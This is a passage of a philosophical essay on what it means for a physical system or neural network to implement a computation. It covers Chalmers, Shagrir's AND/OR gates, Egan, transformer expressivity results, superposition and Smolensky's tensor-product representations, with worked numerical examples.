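| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
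| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

If the dial is at 1, the object goes through A and B in turn, and it would have gone through C and D if the dial had been at 2. So every object with a dial and a clock that never runs out of states implements every automaton that takes no input, even under the stricter test. Chalmers attributes this to the automata. Without input, their states can only follow one another in a line until they enter a loop, and a clock does that too.

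Inputs make this harder, since the next state depends on the input as well as the present state, but they don't rule it out. Suppose one device outputs 0 whatever number we give it, and another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. We add a dial to the simple device, along with a list of all the inputs it has received. The list is different after every history of inputs, so we can match each history with the state that the prime-checker would have reached. The simple device then implements the prime-checker, which Chalmers finds counterintuitive.

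He solves this by describing computations with states that have parts. A state of what he calls a *combinatorial state automaton* is a list of values, like the symbols on a Turing machine's tape. Each entry in the list must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules must hold for every combination of entries. The hidden layer of the tiny network is such a list, with entries h1 and h2. To implement the network, a physical system would have to respond correctly even to h1 = 2 and h2 = 0, a combination that no input produces but that a researcher can produce by intervening.

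Putnam's method fails here. For a system to pass the test by keeping records, each part would have to record the previous state of all the parts. With three parts, the records would triple in length at each step, and after a hundred steps they would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. No realistic object could hold records that long. Even if some pattern in Searle's wall matches one run of WordStar, the wall almost certainly doesn't have the parts and connections needed to match the program's other possible runs.

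Even with this reply, an impossibly large record-keeper would still count as an implementation, and Chalmers thinks it shouldn't. He suggests requiring a single mechanism behind each rule, but doesn't develop the idea. Requiring separate regions may also be too strict, because ordinary computers move stored values around in memory as space becomes free. But without some requirement of this kind, states with parts would be no harder to implement than states without them.

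Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers with a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open physical system implements the *trace* of an automaton running a program. Chalmers could accept that the rock's states match a trace but would deny that this is enough to implement the program. This seems the right answer for someone who wants to explain a mechanism, because a trace gives no information about what would happen if one changed a part.

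More recent work on neural networks starts from the same reply. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) call the reply highly suggestive but ask exactly which mappings between system and computation should be allowed. They require that interventions on the system have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the computation. They worry that loose mappings would also allow too many claims about what the system represents.

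Chalmers grants that most systems implement more than one automaton, and that which one we describe may depend on our purposes. He thinks this is harmless because each description is still objectively true or false. Not every system fits every description, and Harnad similarly denied that everything can support every systematic interpretation.

### One device, two functions

A simple device shows how much this concession allows. It has two input wires and one output wire, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high.

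| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

In the third column, the device is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. In the last column, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Both readings cover every possible input and pass Chalmers's test. The philosopher Ned Block discussed the case in the 1990s.

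One might say that this is a single table with the names 0 and 1 swapped, and that the choice of names is no more important here than it was for the exclusive-or network. Shagrir has a version that blocks this answer. His device has three voltage levels: low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium in all other cases. To describe the device with 0s and 1s, we have to put the medium level with one of the others. (The order of the two inputs makes no difference.)

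| Input voltages | Output voltage | If medium counts as 0 | If medium counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium, medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium, low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

High is 1 and low is 0 in both columns, but the device is an AND gate if medium counts as 0 and an OR gate if medium counts as 1. The two descriptions differ in which voltages they treat as the same, not in the names for high and low. In the terms used for the tiny network, the two-level device leaves the coding open, and the three-level device also leaves the *grouping* open.

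These groups, unlike the ones Putnam made for the rock, consist of neighbouring voltages, which is how engineers define 0s and 1s in real circuits. Shagrir had argued earlier, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, that theories of implementation designed to exclude Putnam's rock are consistent with systems that implement several complex automata at once. He doesn't claim that every object is like this, or that such circuits would be economical to build.

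Another three-level device outputs high when both inputs are high, low when at least one is low, and medium otherwise. It is an AND gate whether medium counts as 0 or as 1, but a run with two medium inputs counts as 0, 0 → 0 in the first case and as 1, 1 → 1 in the second. Yet another device is an exclusive-or gate if medium counts as 0 and an OR gate if medium counts as 1.

The same problem arises in larger machines. Shagrir combines the AND/OR device with the exclusive-or/OR device and gives both the same two inputs. If medium counts as 0, the pair adds two binary digits, with AND giving the digit to carry and exclusive-or giving the digit to write down. This combination of AND and exclusive-or is also one of the readings that fitted h2 and y in the tiny network. If medium counts as 1, both devices are OR gates, and the pair no longer adds, because inputs of 1 and 1 give outputs of 1 and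 1, which is not their sum.

### Shagrir's argument for the semantic view

From devices like these Shagrir argues for the *semantic view*, on which what a system's states are about helps to determine which computation it performs. He sets the argument out in steps:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify the system by what it computes, we may count one of these automata in one setting and a different one in another setting.
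3. So there must be something that determines which automaton counts in a given setting.
4. What determines this is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.

To support the second step, he imagines one person adding with the pair of three-level devices and another adding with a machine that can only add. We would say that the two machines perform the same computation. We would stop saying this if the first person later used the pair for a task that needed two OR gates.

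To illustrate the fourth view, suppose a low output voltage of the AND/OR device stands for apples, while medium and high both stand for oranges. The device then computes OR. If medium stood for apples, it would compute AND. Replacing apples with pears throughout wouldn't change the computation, because the voltages would still be grouped the same way. So even on this view, content matters only because it determines which voltages count as the same. Someone who knew which voltages had the same content, but not what that content was, could still identify the computation.

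The semantic view has stronger and weaker versions. Jerry Fodor, one of the main defenders of the idea that thinking is computation, held that computational processes operate on representations but respond only to their syntax. As he put it, "being syntactic is a way of not being semantic." Shagrir agrees that a calculator's circuits respond to voltages and would do the same whatever the voltages meant. But he distinguishes what a process responds to from how to classify it, and uses content only to classify it. Mark Sprevak and Rescorla have also given versions of the argument from simultaneous implementation.

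Few people deny that a system can implement several automata at once. One possible objection, that AND and OR are a single structure under two names, works only for the two-level device. Critics have objected to each of the other three steps.

#### Whether one automaton counts and the others don't

Many opponents of the semantic view hold a *mechanistic view*. They identify a computation by a device's physical organisation and what the device is for, without mentioning what its states represent. Joe Dewhurst, who holds this view, thinks that listing the three-level device's parts, its three types of voltage and how they interact is enough to describe what it computes. He agrees with Shagrir that the device is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate until its states have content, but he concludes that "AND gate" is not the name of a computation.

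Dimitri Coelho Mollo, also a mechanist, thinks Dewhurst ties computation too closely to physical details. If particular voltages were part of the computation, a device that worked the same way at different voltages would perform a different computation. He replaces the voltages with three arbitrary labels, A, B and C, and identifies the computation with the resulting table. On this proposal, a device with three levels never performs the same computation as a device with two. He thinks this is correct, because the third level makes a device more versatile.

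Shagrir answers with the example of a factory whose sensors all work by computing the same function, and we call them equivalent. Someone then discovers that a few of them have an extra voltage level that plays no part in their work. Shagrir doubts that anyone would say those sensors had been performing a different computation all along. He also thinks that the mechanists' standard has no natural stopping point, since a device that treated 0 to 1 volt differently from 1.5 to 3 volts would again compute something new. Dewhurst concedes that the argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that no two systems ever perform the same computation, and that he isn't sure how mechanists should respond. He suggests letting experts pick out the properties that matter for whatever they want to explain. But if the experts can pick out AND and ignore the third level, they are doing what Shagrir's second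 step describes.

Scientific practice seems to support Shagrir's view on this point. David Marr explained edge detection by saying that the visual system computes a certain mathematical function of the image, and his explanation doesn't depend on whether the cells involved make finer distinctions than the function needs. The mechanists can still say that the full table is more basic, because anyone who has it can derive both AND and OR.

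#### Whether anything has to decide

Shagrir considers a possible objection to the claim that something must determine which automaton counts as the one a device computes. The objection is that a piece of wood and a piece of metal can have the same temperature, and we need no extra fact to classify them together. He replies that we also need no extra fact to say that two devices both *implement* AND. We need one only to say that a device computes AND and not OR.

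Marcin Miłkowski has proposed that we identify a system's computational structure with the whole set of automata it implements, so that we don't have to choose one of them. Shagrir objects that two sensors that do the same job in the same way would then count as computationally different if one also happened to implement another automaton. One could answer that the sensors share one computation and differ in another. This is roughly Chalmers's position, and nothing about the devices seems to rule it out.

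#### Whether content does the deciding

Gualtiero Piccinini, the best-known defender of the mechanistic view, accepts that facts outside a device can determine what it computes, but denies that these must be facts about content. He argues that in many cases it is enough to look at what the device is connected to. Suppose the output of the AND/OR device controls an arm that moves when the voltage is high and stays still when it is medium or low. We can then group medium with low and conclude that the device computes AND, without saying what any voltage represents.

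But the medium voltage may move the arm a little. We then have to decide whether a small movement counts as a movement, so it is still unsettled whether medium belongs with low or high. We could instead group the voltages by what the arm reaches. If only large movements reach apples, medium again belongs with low, but if small movements reach small apples, the grouping is unsettled again. Shagrir claims that nobody has yet given a successful account of this type, but doesn't claim to have proved that none is possible.

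The same objection applies to content. If the medium voltage stands for small apples, we can ask whether small apples and large apples are one content or two. Shagrir's examples avoid this question because he stipulates that two voltages both stand for apples, or both for oranges. A mechanist who could stipulate that two movements are of the same type would avoid the objection too. So the examples don't show that content determines how to group the voltages any better than function does.

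In Shagrir's other argument, a device's low voltage stands for apples and its medium and high voltages stand for oranges, but its arm moves only when the voltage is high, so content and function group the voltages differently. He argues that we need the OR description to explain how the device sorts apples from oranges, and that scientists count such explanations as computational. He allows that the AND description might explain the arm's movement. The right description therefore seems to depend on whether we want to explain the sorting or the arm, and it isn't clear why one description should be *the* computation.

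Piccinini's more general complaint is that philosophers had hoped to explain how mental states come to be about things partly by saying what the brain computes, and they would be arguing in a circle if what the brain computes depends on what its states are about. Shagrir accepts that computation can't provide content on its own, but thinks there is no circle if a theory also explains the content of computational states in some other way.

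### Egan and the mathematical function

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, takes a position between these two camps. She argues, most recently in *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), that a computational theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes. It does so with two mappings. The first groups physical states into vehicles, and the second assigns numbers or other mathematical values to the vehicles. Egan considers an account of what the values are about, such as edges in an image or the position of an eye, to be a useful gloss on the theory rather than part of it.

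In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a comment on the book, Shagrir argues that both mappings are open to the doubts that the gates raise. He imagines a gate connected to two pressure sensors and an arm. His gate is the mirror image of the two-level device above, but the example works equally well with either. In one arrangement, pressing a sensor raises its voltage and a high output moves the arm. The arm then moves only if we press both sensors, and we would explain this by saying that the gate computes AND. In the other, pressing a sensor lowers its voltage and a low output moves the arm. Pressing either sensor is now enough to move the arm, and we would say that the same gate computes OR. Egan holds that the function is essential to the theory, so she needs to say what makes it AND in one case and OR in the other. Shagrir's own answer is that the voltages represent different things.

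Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that ordinary causal facts are enough. The gate's organisation determines how it responds to each voltage, and the sensors determine which voltages it receives. These facts may make it natural to say that a voltage represents pressure, but they explain the arm's behaviour whether or not we say so. She thinks that how the gate behaves under the different voltages fully determines its computational description.

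Egan is surely right that the causal facts explain when the arm moves, but it is less clear that they determine which mathematical function the gate computes. "The arm moves if either sensor is pressed" describes the same facts as "the arm stays still only if neither sensor is pressed". If 1 stands for pressing and moving, the function is OR. If 1 stands for not pressing and staying still, it is AND. We have to choose what 1 stands for, because the wiring and the gate don't determine it. Shagrir warns that if computational theories don't distinguish AND from OR, mathematical content becomes a gloss as well. Egan could avoid this by saying that the theory needs only the structure the two descriptions share, but then the theory would no longer specify whether the function is AND or OR. Her reply is also about a gate with two voltage levels, so it doesn't settle how to classify a medium voltage.

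The dispute continues. Shagrir reports that Neal Anderson and Piccinini, in a 2024 book, and Colin Klein, in a forthcoming paper, agree with those who leave the assignment of 0s and 1s out of computational theories. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) still hold that function determines the computation, but they look for the relevant function in a system's environment instead of its immediate connections. Others appeal to the explainer's perspective, though Shagrir suspects this approach is not realist enough for Egan.

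### Users and observers

Most of these philosophers think something outside the gate makes it an AND gate, but that something need not be an interpreter. Searle spoke of an "agent or observer" who treats physical states as symbols, but a device's users and its observers are in different positions. Piccinini holds that a laptop's purpose depends on the goals of the people who design or use it. Coelho Mollo adds that the laptop's function is no less objective for depending on minds, since someone who merely looks at the laptop can't change that function. Shagrir notes that supporters of the semantic view can say the same about the contents of a laptop's states.

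So if a company builds the three-level device into an adding machine, and people use the machine to add, the device computes AND even for an observer who would rather interpret it as OR. That interpretation comes from people, but it isn't an *external semantics*, because the device's use determines it. If a device of the same kind formed by accident and nobody used it, it would still turn two medium voltages into a medium voltage, but no fact about its use would favour AND over OR.

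## Neural networks compared with symbol machines

A Turing machine moves along a tape and follows a table of rules for reading and writing marks. A neural network has no tape or table, and its states are lists of numbers. These differences have surprisingly little effect on what the two can compute. They may matter more for how their computations get their meaning, because it isn't obvious that a network's numbers are symbols.

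### What networks can compute

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described networks whose units are either on or off. A unit switches on when enough of its inputs are on. With two inputs, a threshold of two gives AND and a threshold of one gives OR. Some inputs can also hold a unit off, which gives NOT, so a large enough network can compute any function of a fixed number of true-or-false inputs. Loops add memory, since a unit can help keep itself on. But a finite network has a finite number of on-off patterns (twenty units have 2^20, about a million), while a Turing machine's tape is unlimited, so McCulloch and Pitts had to give their network a tape to match a Turing machine.

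Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag got rid of the tape in the early 1990s by storing its contents in the digits of the activations. Suppose one activation, q, has to hold a pile of binary digits, of which only the top one is within reach. Write 1 for every 0 and 3 for every 1, and treat the result as a fraction in base four. The pile 1011, with its top on the left, becomes 0.3133 in base four, which is 223/256, or about 0.871. The units use a fixed function that turns numbers below 0 into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1. A few sums now do everything:

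- To find the top digit, compute 4q − 2 and apply the function. Here the sum is about 1.48, which becomes 1.
- To remove a 1 from the top, compute 4q − 3. This leaves 31/64, which is 0.133 in base four and stands for the pile 011. To remove a 0, compute 4q − 1.
- To add a digit, compute q/4 + 3/4 for a 1 or q/4 + 1/4 for a 0.

Two piles make a tape, with one pile for the squares on each side of the head. A network with a fixed number of units can therefore imitate any Turing machine, using only a constant number of steps for each of the machine's steps. But each digit in a pile takes up two binary digits of the activation, so a 32-bit number could hold sixteen at most. Siegelmann and Sontag also showed that networks could compute functions no Turing machine can compute if their weights had infinitely many digits. However, the digits of a weight could simply list which programs halt, so the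 answers would be in the network from the start, as they were in Shapiro's halting notation.

Chat assistants run on *transformers*, networks that process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer's layers use an operation called attention to combine information from different places in the text. The network produces each new token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. Jorge Pérez, Javier Marinković and Pablo Barceló showed in 2019 that a transformer can imitate any Turing machine if its numbers have unlimited precision and it can produce as many tokens as the calculation needs. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal later studied transformers closer to real hardware, in which the number of digits of precision grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. If such a transformer has to answer immediately, it can solve only problems that a certain class of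 shallow circuits can solve. If it can first write intermediate tokens, up to a number that grows as a polynomial of the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time.

These proofs concern weights that someone could choose. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) proves a similar result about an existing model, a version of Meta's Llama 4. The proof uses a Lag system, a kind of rule system that dates from 1963. It reads the first two symbols of a string, adds the output of the matching rule to the end, moves forward one symbol and repeats. A Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules can simulate a universal Turing machine. Lewandowski and colleagues found a prompt that makes Llama 4 give the right output for every rule. They always took the most probable token, so the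 output was the same each time. The string serves as the memory. It is stored outside the model and can grow without limit, while the model receives only the prompt and two symbols at a time.

Lewandowski and colleagues then did the same with untrained networks, whose weights were random. They trained only a codebook that translated the 249 symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. Once a network exceeded a minimum size, which depended on its design, they could find a codebook that made it execute all 1,857 rules. They conclude that training makes a language model easier to program, not more powerful. The codebook clearly contributes a lot to the result, but it covers only 249 symbols, so it can't contain the answers to infinitely many questions.

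A random network and Llama 4 can therefore compute the same functions, but that doesn't mean they work in the same way. These results show that someone can make a network do whatever a Turing machine does by choosing the right weights, prompt or codebook. Like the Church-Turing thesis, they don't explain how Llama 4 adds two numbers.

### Symbols underneath the numbers

Almost every neural network is a program on a digital computer, which stores each weight and activation as a string of bits. The computer's circuits combine these strings by rules about their shapes, as the add-one machine does, so at this level a neural network is a symbol manipulator. In *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, Harnad (1993) thought that a simulated network with symbols as inputs and outputs would probably meet the technical definition of a symbol system. A chat assistant is a network of this kind because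 it turns text into text.

When a computer runs a neural network, the symbols it manipulates are bit strings that stand for numbers, not for dogs or elephants. The bit strings are arbitrary, since another format for storing 0.871 would work just as well. That doesn't make the number arbitrary, because changing an activation from 0.871 to 0.3 might well change the output. So the network's own states may or may not be like symbols, even though the computer runs the network by manipulating symbols.

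### Operating on parts smaller than contents

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gave a well-known account of how neural networks differ from symbol machines. (Connectionism is the older name for modelling the mind with neural networks.) In a traditional AI program, the symbols that refer to things are also the items that the program moves around. Where the program has one symbol, a network has the activities of many units, which Smolensky called *subsymbols*. A single step in the program, such as fetching an item from memory, corresponds to many small numerical operations in the network.

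Chalmers (1992), in *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, calls computation *subsymbolic* when its basic operations apply to parts smaller than the states that have content. In LISP, a programming language popular in early AI, the operations apply to the same items that have content. For example, the atom ELEPHANT refers to elephants, and the program can't break it into smaller parts. In a typical neural network, the operations apply to single units and connections, while the content belongs to patterns over many units.

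This definition doesn't depend on hardware. A Turing machine can run a subsymbolic model, and a network with one unit for "dog" and another for "cat" counts as symbolic. A computer also stores ELEPHANT as several bits, but Chalmers argues that this doesn't make the LISP program subsymbolic, because the program always handles those bits as a block and any other block would work as well. In a network, each unit in a pattern has its own effects. He adds that a system is truly subsymbolic only if we can't redescribe it as a symbolic system at a higher level.

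The tiny network shows how much the definition depends on interpretation. If we read h1 as the number of inputs that are on and h2 as "both are on", each unit has a content, and the network is symbolic. If we use the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) as features, the second feature is a pattern over both units, and the network looks subsymbolic. Since the symbolic description exists, Chalmers would presumably count the network as symbolic. But in a large network, we have to search for such a description, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Chalmers says that he uses "representation" for whatever we interpret, without assuming that it has a meaning of its own.

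Smolensky and Chalmers also use the same word but disagree about whether single units have content. In his 1988 paper, Smolensky says that the numerical variables in a network correspond to fine-grained features, below the level of the concepts people consciously use. A single unit may therefore have content, even if there is no ordinary name for it. Chalmers says that single units aren't meant to carry any content. If Smolensky is right about a particular network, its operations apply to items with content, but that content is finer-grained than a concept like "dog".

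Chalmers drew his distinction to answer Searle, who argued that syntax is never enough for semantics. Without some restriction, this principle would imply that brains have no semantics either, because neurons also respond only to properties of signals that have nothing to do with meaning. Chalmers thinks the principle is plausible when syntax and semantics concern the same items, as they do in LISP. The atom ELEPHANT has no internal structure, and the program would work equally well if the atom were labelled APPLE. He argues that the patterns in a network do have internal structure and are not interchangeable. If we swapped the pattern for elephant with the pattern for dog, the network would stop working properly, and changing the weights to compensate would interfere with everything else the network represents.

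### Which changes leave the behaviour alone

Exchanging two symbols would break a Turing machine too, if we exchanged them on the tape but not in the rules. The add-one machine kept working when we replaced 0 and 1 with P and Q only because we replaced them in both places. A fair comparison must therefore allow us to adjust a network's weights whenever we change its states. Whether the network then behaves as before depends on which part of it we change.

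The easiest case is the numbering of tokens, which is as arbitrary as Turing's marks. A language model's vocabulary is a numbered list, and the model uses a token's number only to look up the corresponding vector in a table. If we renumber the tokens and reorder both the table and the list of possible outputs to match, every token keeps the same vector. In matrix notation, a token is a column x with a single 1 in it, the table is a matrix E, and the lookup gives Ex. Renumbering with a permutation matrix P replaces x with Px and E with EP⁻¹, so the lookup gives EP⁻¹Px, which equals Ex.

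Suppose that a later part of the network uses a vector v only through weighted sums, without first applying a function like ReLU to v. This is a linear map, so we can write the result as Bv for some matrix B. If we replace every v with Rv, where R is any matrix that has an inverse, and replace B with BR⁻¹, the result is BR⁻¹Rv, which equals Bv. In a made-up example with two units and four words, a later unit takes a weighted sum that comes to 1 for the two dogs and −1 for the two cats, and these sums stay the same after the replacement.

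| | Original vector | After a quarter turn | After a stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (20, 1) |
| puppy | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (10, 0) |
| cat | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (10, 2) |
| kitten | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Weights of the later unit | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | (0.1, −1) |

The later unit gives the same four results in every column. For "dog", the sums across the columns are 2 − 1, −1 + 2 and 2 − 1. Yet (0, 1) is the vector for "kitten" in the original network and for "puppy" after the quarter turn. So a vector in such a space, taken by itself, is as arbitrary as a mark on a tape.

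Some relations among the vectors stay the same. In every column, the step from "puppy" to "dog" is the same as the step from "kitten" to "cat". The turn also preserves distances, but the stretch does not. "Cat" starts closer to "dog" (about 1.4) than to "puppy" (2), but after the stretch it is about 10 from "dog" and still 2 from "puppy". So a researcher who compares concepts by the distance between their vectors may be measuring something that the network's behaviour doesn't depend on. In a transformer, the main vector that passes from layer to layer is close to this case, because the layers take information from it and add to it through matrices. However, most transformers also divide the vector by a measure of its length before a layer uses it. A stretch would affect that step and a turn would not, so there is more reason to think that distances and angles matter in these models.

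ReLU removes most of this freedom, because it acts on each unit separately. In the tiny network, we can multiply everything that goes into h2 by 3 and divide its outgoing weight by 3:

- h2 = ReLU(3x1 + 3x2 − 3)
- y = ReLU(h1 − (2/3) × h2)

On the input (1, 1), h2 is now 3 instead of 1, and y is still 0. This works for any positive factor, since ReLU(3z) is three times ReLU(z). It fails for negative factors, since ReLU(−1) is 0, not −1. We can also reorder the units, but we can't rotate the space. On (1, 1), the sums that go into h1 and h2 are 2 and 1. A quarter turn makes them −1 and 2, and ReLU changes the −1 to 0. Rotating back gives (2, 0) instead of (2, 1), so the output becomes 2 instead of 0. For ReLU units in general, reordering and positive rescaling are the only linear changes that always work. On inputs where every sum is positive, ReLU does nothing, and the other changes become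 possible again.

Chalmers's claim about elephants and dogs is therefore true of some networks and false of others. In the example with four animals, no linear map can exchange "dog" and "kitten" while leaving the other two in place. "Dog" is half of "cat" plus one and a half times "puppy", so a linear map that keeps those two in place also keeps "dog" in place. But if the four words had vectors in four independent directions, which requires at least four dimensions, a linear map could exchange any two of them and leave the rest alone. The patterns would then be as interchangeable as LISP atoms, even though each was spread over many units. Crowding, or functions like ReLU, prevents such exchanges, and distributing the patterns is not enough on its own. Language models are crowded, since their vocabularies contain far more tokens than their vectors have dimensions.

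Even in a crowded space, relations don't rule out every reinterpretation. If we exchange the two coordinates of every vector in the example, "dog" trades places with "cat" and "puppy" with "kitten". All the distances and differences stay as they were, so the relations among the four vectors don't determine which pair are the dogs. Harnad's example of swapping "and" with "or" worked in the same way. (Structural theories of content, which try to get meaning out of such relations, have to deal with this.)

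Harnad agrees with the cognitive scientists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater that a network's patterns are non-arbitrary only in relation to the structure of its inputs. If the inputs are themselves symbols, their correlation with the network's internal states only links one set of ungrounded items to another. For example, "cat" may be near "dog" in a network because people use the two words in similar sentences, which would be primarily a fact about the words rather than the animals.

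### More features than units

Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, contrasts distributed representation with *local* representation, where one active unit corresponds to one constituent of a structure. He notes that distributed patterns allow many more representations for the same number of units, and that similar things can have similar patterns. With two units, features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) count as distributed. But these directions are perpendicular, so we can measure one feature without interference from the other, and two units don't allow a third direction perpendicular to both.

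A network can still represent more features than it has units if it tolerates some interference between them. Researchers call this *superposition*. For example, two units can represent three features whose directions are a third of a turn apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To measure a feature, we multiply each unit's activation by the corresponding number in the feature's direction, add the results and apply ReLU.

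| Features present | Vector | A measures | B measures | C measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that occurs alone comes through perfectly. When only A occurs, for example, it makes the sums for B and C negative, and ReLU turns these into 0. When two features occur together, each comes through at half strength, and when all three do, they cancel out. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained small networks and found that the networks learned such arrangements when features were rare enough.

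This makes it hard to infer what a network represents from its activations. If the first unit is at 0.5, A may be present with B, with C, or alone at half strength. Looking at both units helps, but the vector (0.5, 0.87) equals both A plus B and minus C. Choosing between these descriptions requires assumptions about features, such as that they are never negative and that only a few are present at once. Sparse autoencoders build in assumptions like these.

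### Steps that depend on what the states are about

Shea (2021), in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, compares the steps between states rather than the states themselves. A network that classifies photographs might output "train" for patterns in one region of its input space. This step is good because those patterns tend to come from pictures of trains, but it gives no guidance about which patterns should lead to "cherry". Shea calls such a step *content-specific*. The inference "All sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies" would be equally good if it were about robins flying or meerkats being skittish. Shea calls this step *non-content-specific* because it preserves truth whatever the contents are.

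The sparrow inference uses no variables, since "sparrow" and "Abe" have definite meanings, so Shea's distinction is more general than the one between systems with and without variables. It also differs from the distinction between symbols and networks. Someone might infer "Fido barks" directly from "Fido is a dog", without using the general premise that dogs bark. This is a content-specific step between concepts, and a program could take the same step with symbols, using a rule that replaces DOG with BARKS.

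The kind of step a network takes depends on the level at which we describe it. Every unit in the photograph classifier adds up weighted inputs and applies the same function, whatever the picture. Shea's claim is about the larger patterns that carry content. He cites work by Güçlü and van Gerven on an image network whose successive layers respond to edges and blobs, then to contours and textures, and then to parts of objects. Different arrangements of edges lead to different shapes, which suggests a large collection of content-specific steps. In language models, by contrast, some components seem to follow relations that hold across many subjects, such as which noun a pronoun refers to.

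A content-specific system is fast once trained, but it needs many examples and, in effect, separate machinery for each kind of input. A system that applies one general procedure to stored records can use a new record immediately, but it has more to search through as the records accumulate. Shea's main example of a network that combines the two is the differentiable neural computer, which Alex Graves and colleagues built in 2016. It has a separate memory, and it compares its present state with stored states in the same way whatever they contain.

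The distinction matters for the question of external meaning because we need contents to explain why a content-specific step is *correct*. The weights and the input are enough to explain why the step *happens*, but nothing in the arithmetic makes "train" the right output for a certain array of pixels. We can explain more of the sparrow inference without contents, because the form of the sentences shows that the conclusion follows from the premises.

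### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, argued that a neural network can't both explain *systematicity* and be a rival to the symbolic theory. Systematicity is the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A symbol system explains this easily, because both thoughts consist of the same symbols in a different arrangement, and the rules respond to the arrangement. In a network, the two thoughts could be unrelated patterns, and the network could be trained to produce one without the other. If a network's states have no parts that can recombine, it doesn't explain systematicity. If they do have such parts, and the network's processes respond to them, then the network is a way of building a symbol system and not an alternative to one.

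Harnad puts part of this even more simply: "if we have systematicity, we have symbols".

Smolensky replied by showing how vectors could have parts without being symbols in the old sense. He treats a structure as a set of *roles*, each with a *filler*. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary fills the role of loved. The verb could have its own role, but two roles are enough to show the method. John could be the vector (1, 2), Mary (3, 1), the role of lover (1, 1) and the role of loved (1, −1). *Binding* a filler to a role means multiplying each number in the filler by each number in the role and writing the results as a grid, which is the *tensor product* of the two vectors.

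| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Mary as loved | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: "John loves Mary" | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |

Four units can hold the sum, with activations 4 and −2 in the first row and 3 and 1 in the second. To find the lover, we multiply each row by the role (1, 1) entry by entry, add the products, and divide by 2, which is the role's dot product with itself. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so the lover is (1, 2), John. With the role (1, −1), the rows give (4 + 2)/2 = 3 and (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the loved one is (3, 1), Mary. Adding only the vectors for John and Mary would give (4, 3) whoever loved whom.

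The same method gives the activations 4, 2, 3 and −1 for "Mary loves John", which differ from those for "John loves Mary" only in the signs of the second and fourth numbers. So a network can exchange the lover and the loved by flipping those two signs, in one step that acts on all four units at once. It does not take out John or Mary and put them somewhere else. The step works for any two fillers, so it is non-content-specific in Shea's sense, although no single unit stands for John, Mary, the lover or the loved.

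Smolensky proves more generally that one can recover a structure exactly from its vector if the roles are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and so are the fillers. For branching structures, like the trees that linguists draw for sentences, he shows that multiplying by a single matrix can carry out any combination of the basic operations, such as taking out a branch or joining two trees. He concludes that a network can compute symbolic *functions* without symbolic *computation*, because no sequence of operations on symbols describes how it gets from input to output.

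However, the method needs exponentially more numbers as trees get deeper. If a role for one branching takes two numbers, a role ten branchings down takes 2^10, or 1,024, and each of these has to be multiplied by every number in the filler. A space for trees of every depth needs infinitely many dimensions, so a real network would have to stop at some depth or accept interference between roles.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't there. The word "John" is on the page when someone writes "John loves Mary", but John's vector, (1, 2), isn't anywhere in the network when the four units are at 4, −2, 3 and 1. They argued that something absent can't cause anything. Their conclusion doesn't seem to follow, because the four activations would have been different if the lover had been someone else, and a later unit that applies the role (1, 1) responds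 to that difference. Their better objection was that nothing forces a network to use tensor products, so the method shows only that systematicity is *possible* for a network. But nothing forces a symbol machine to be systematic either, since one can write a program with a rule for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John".

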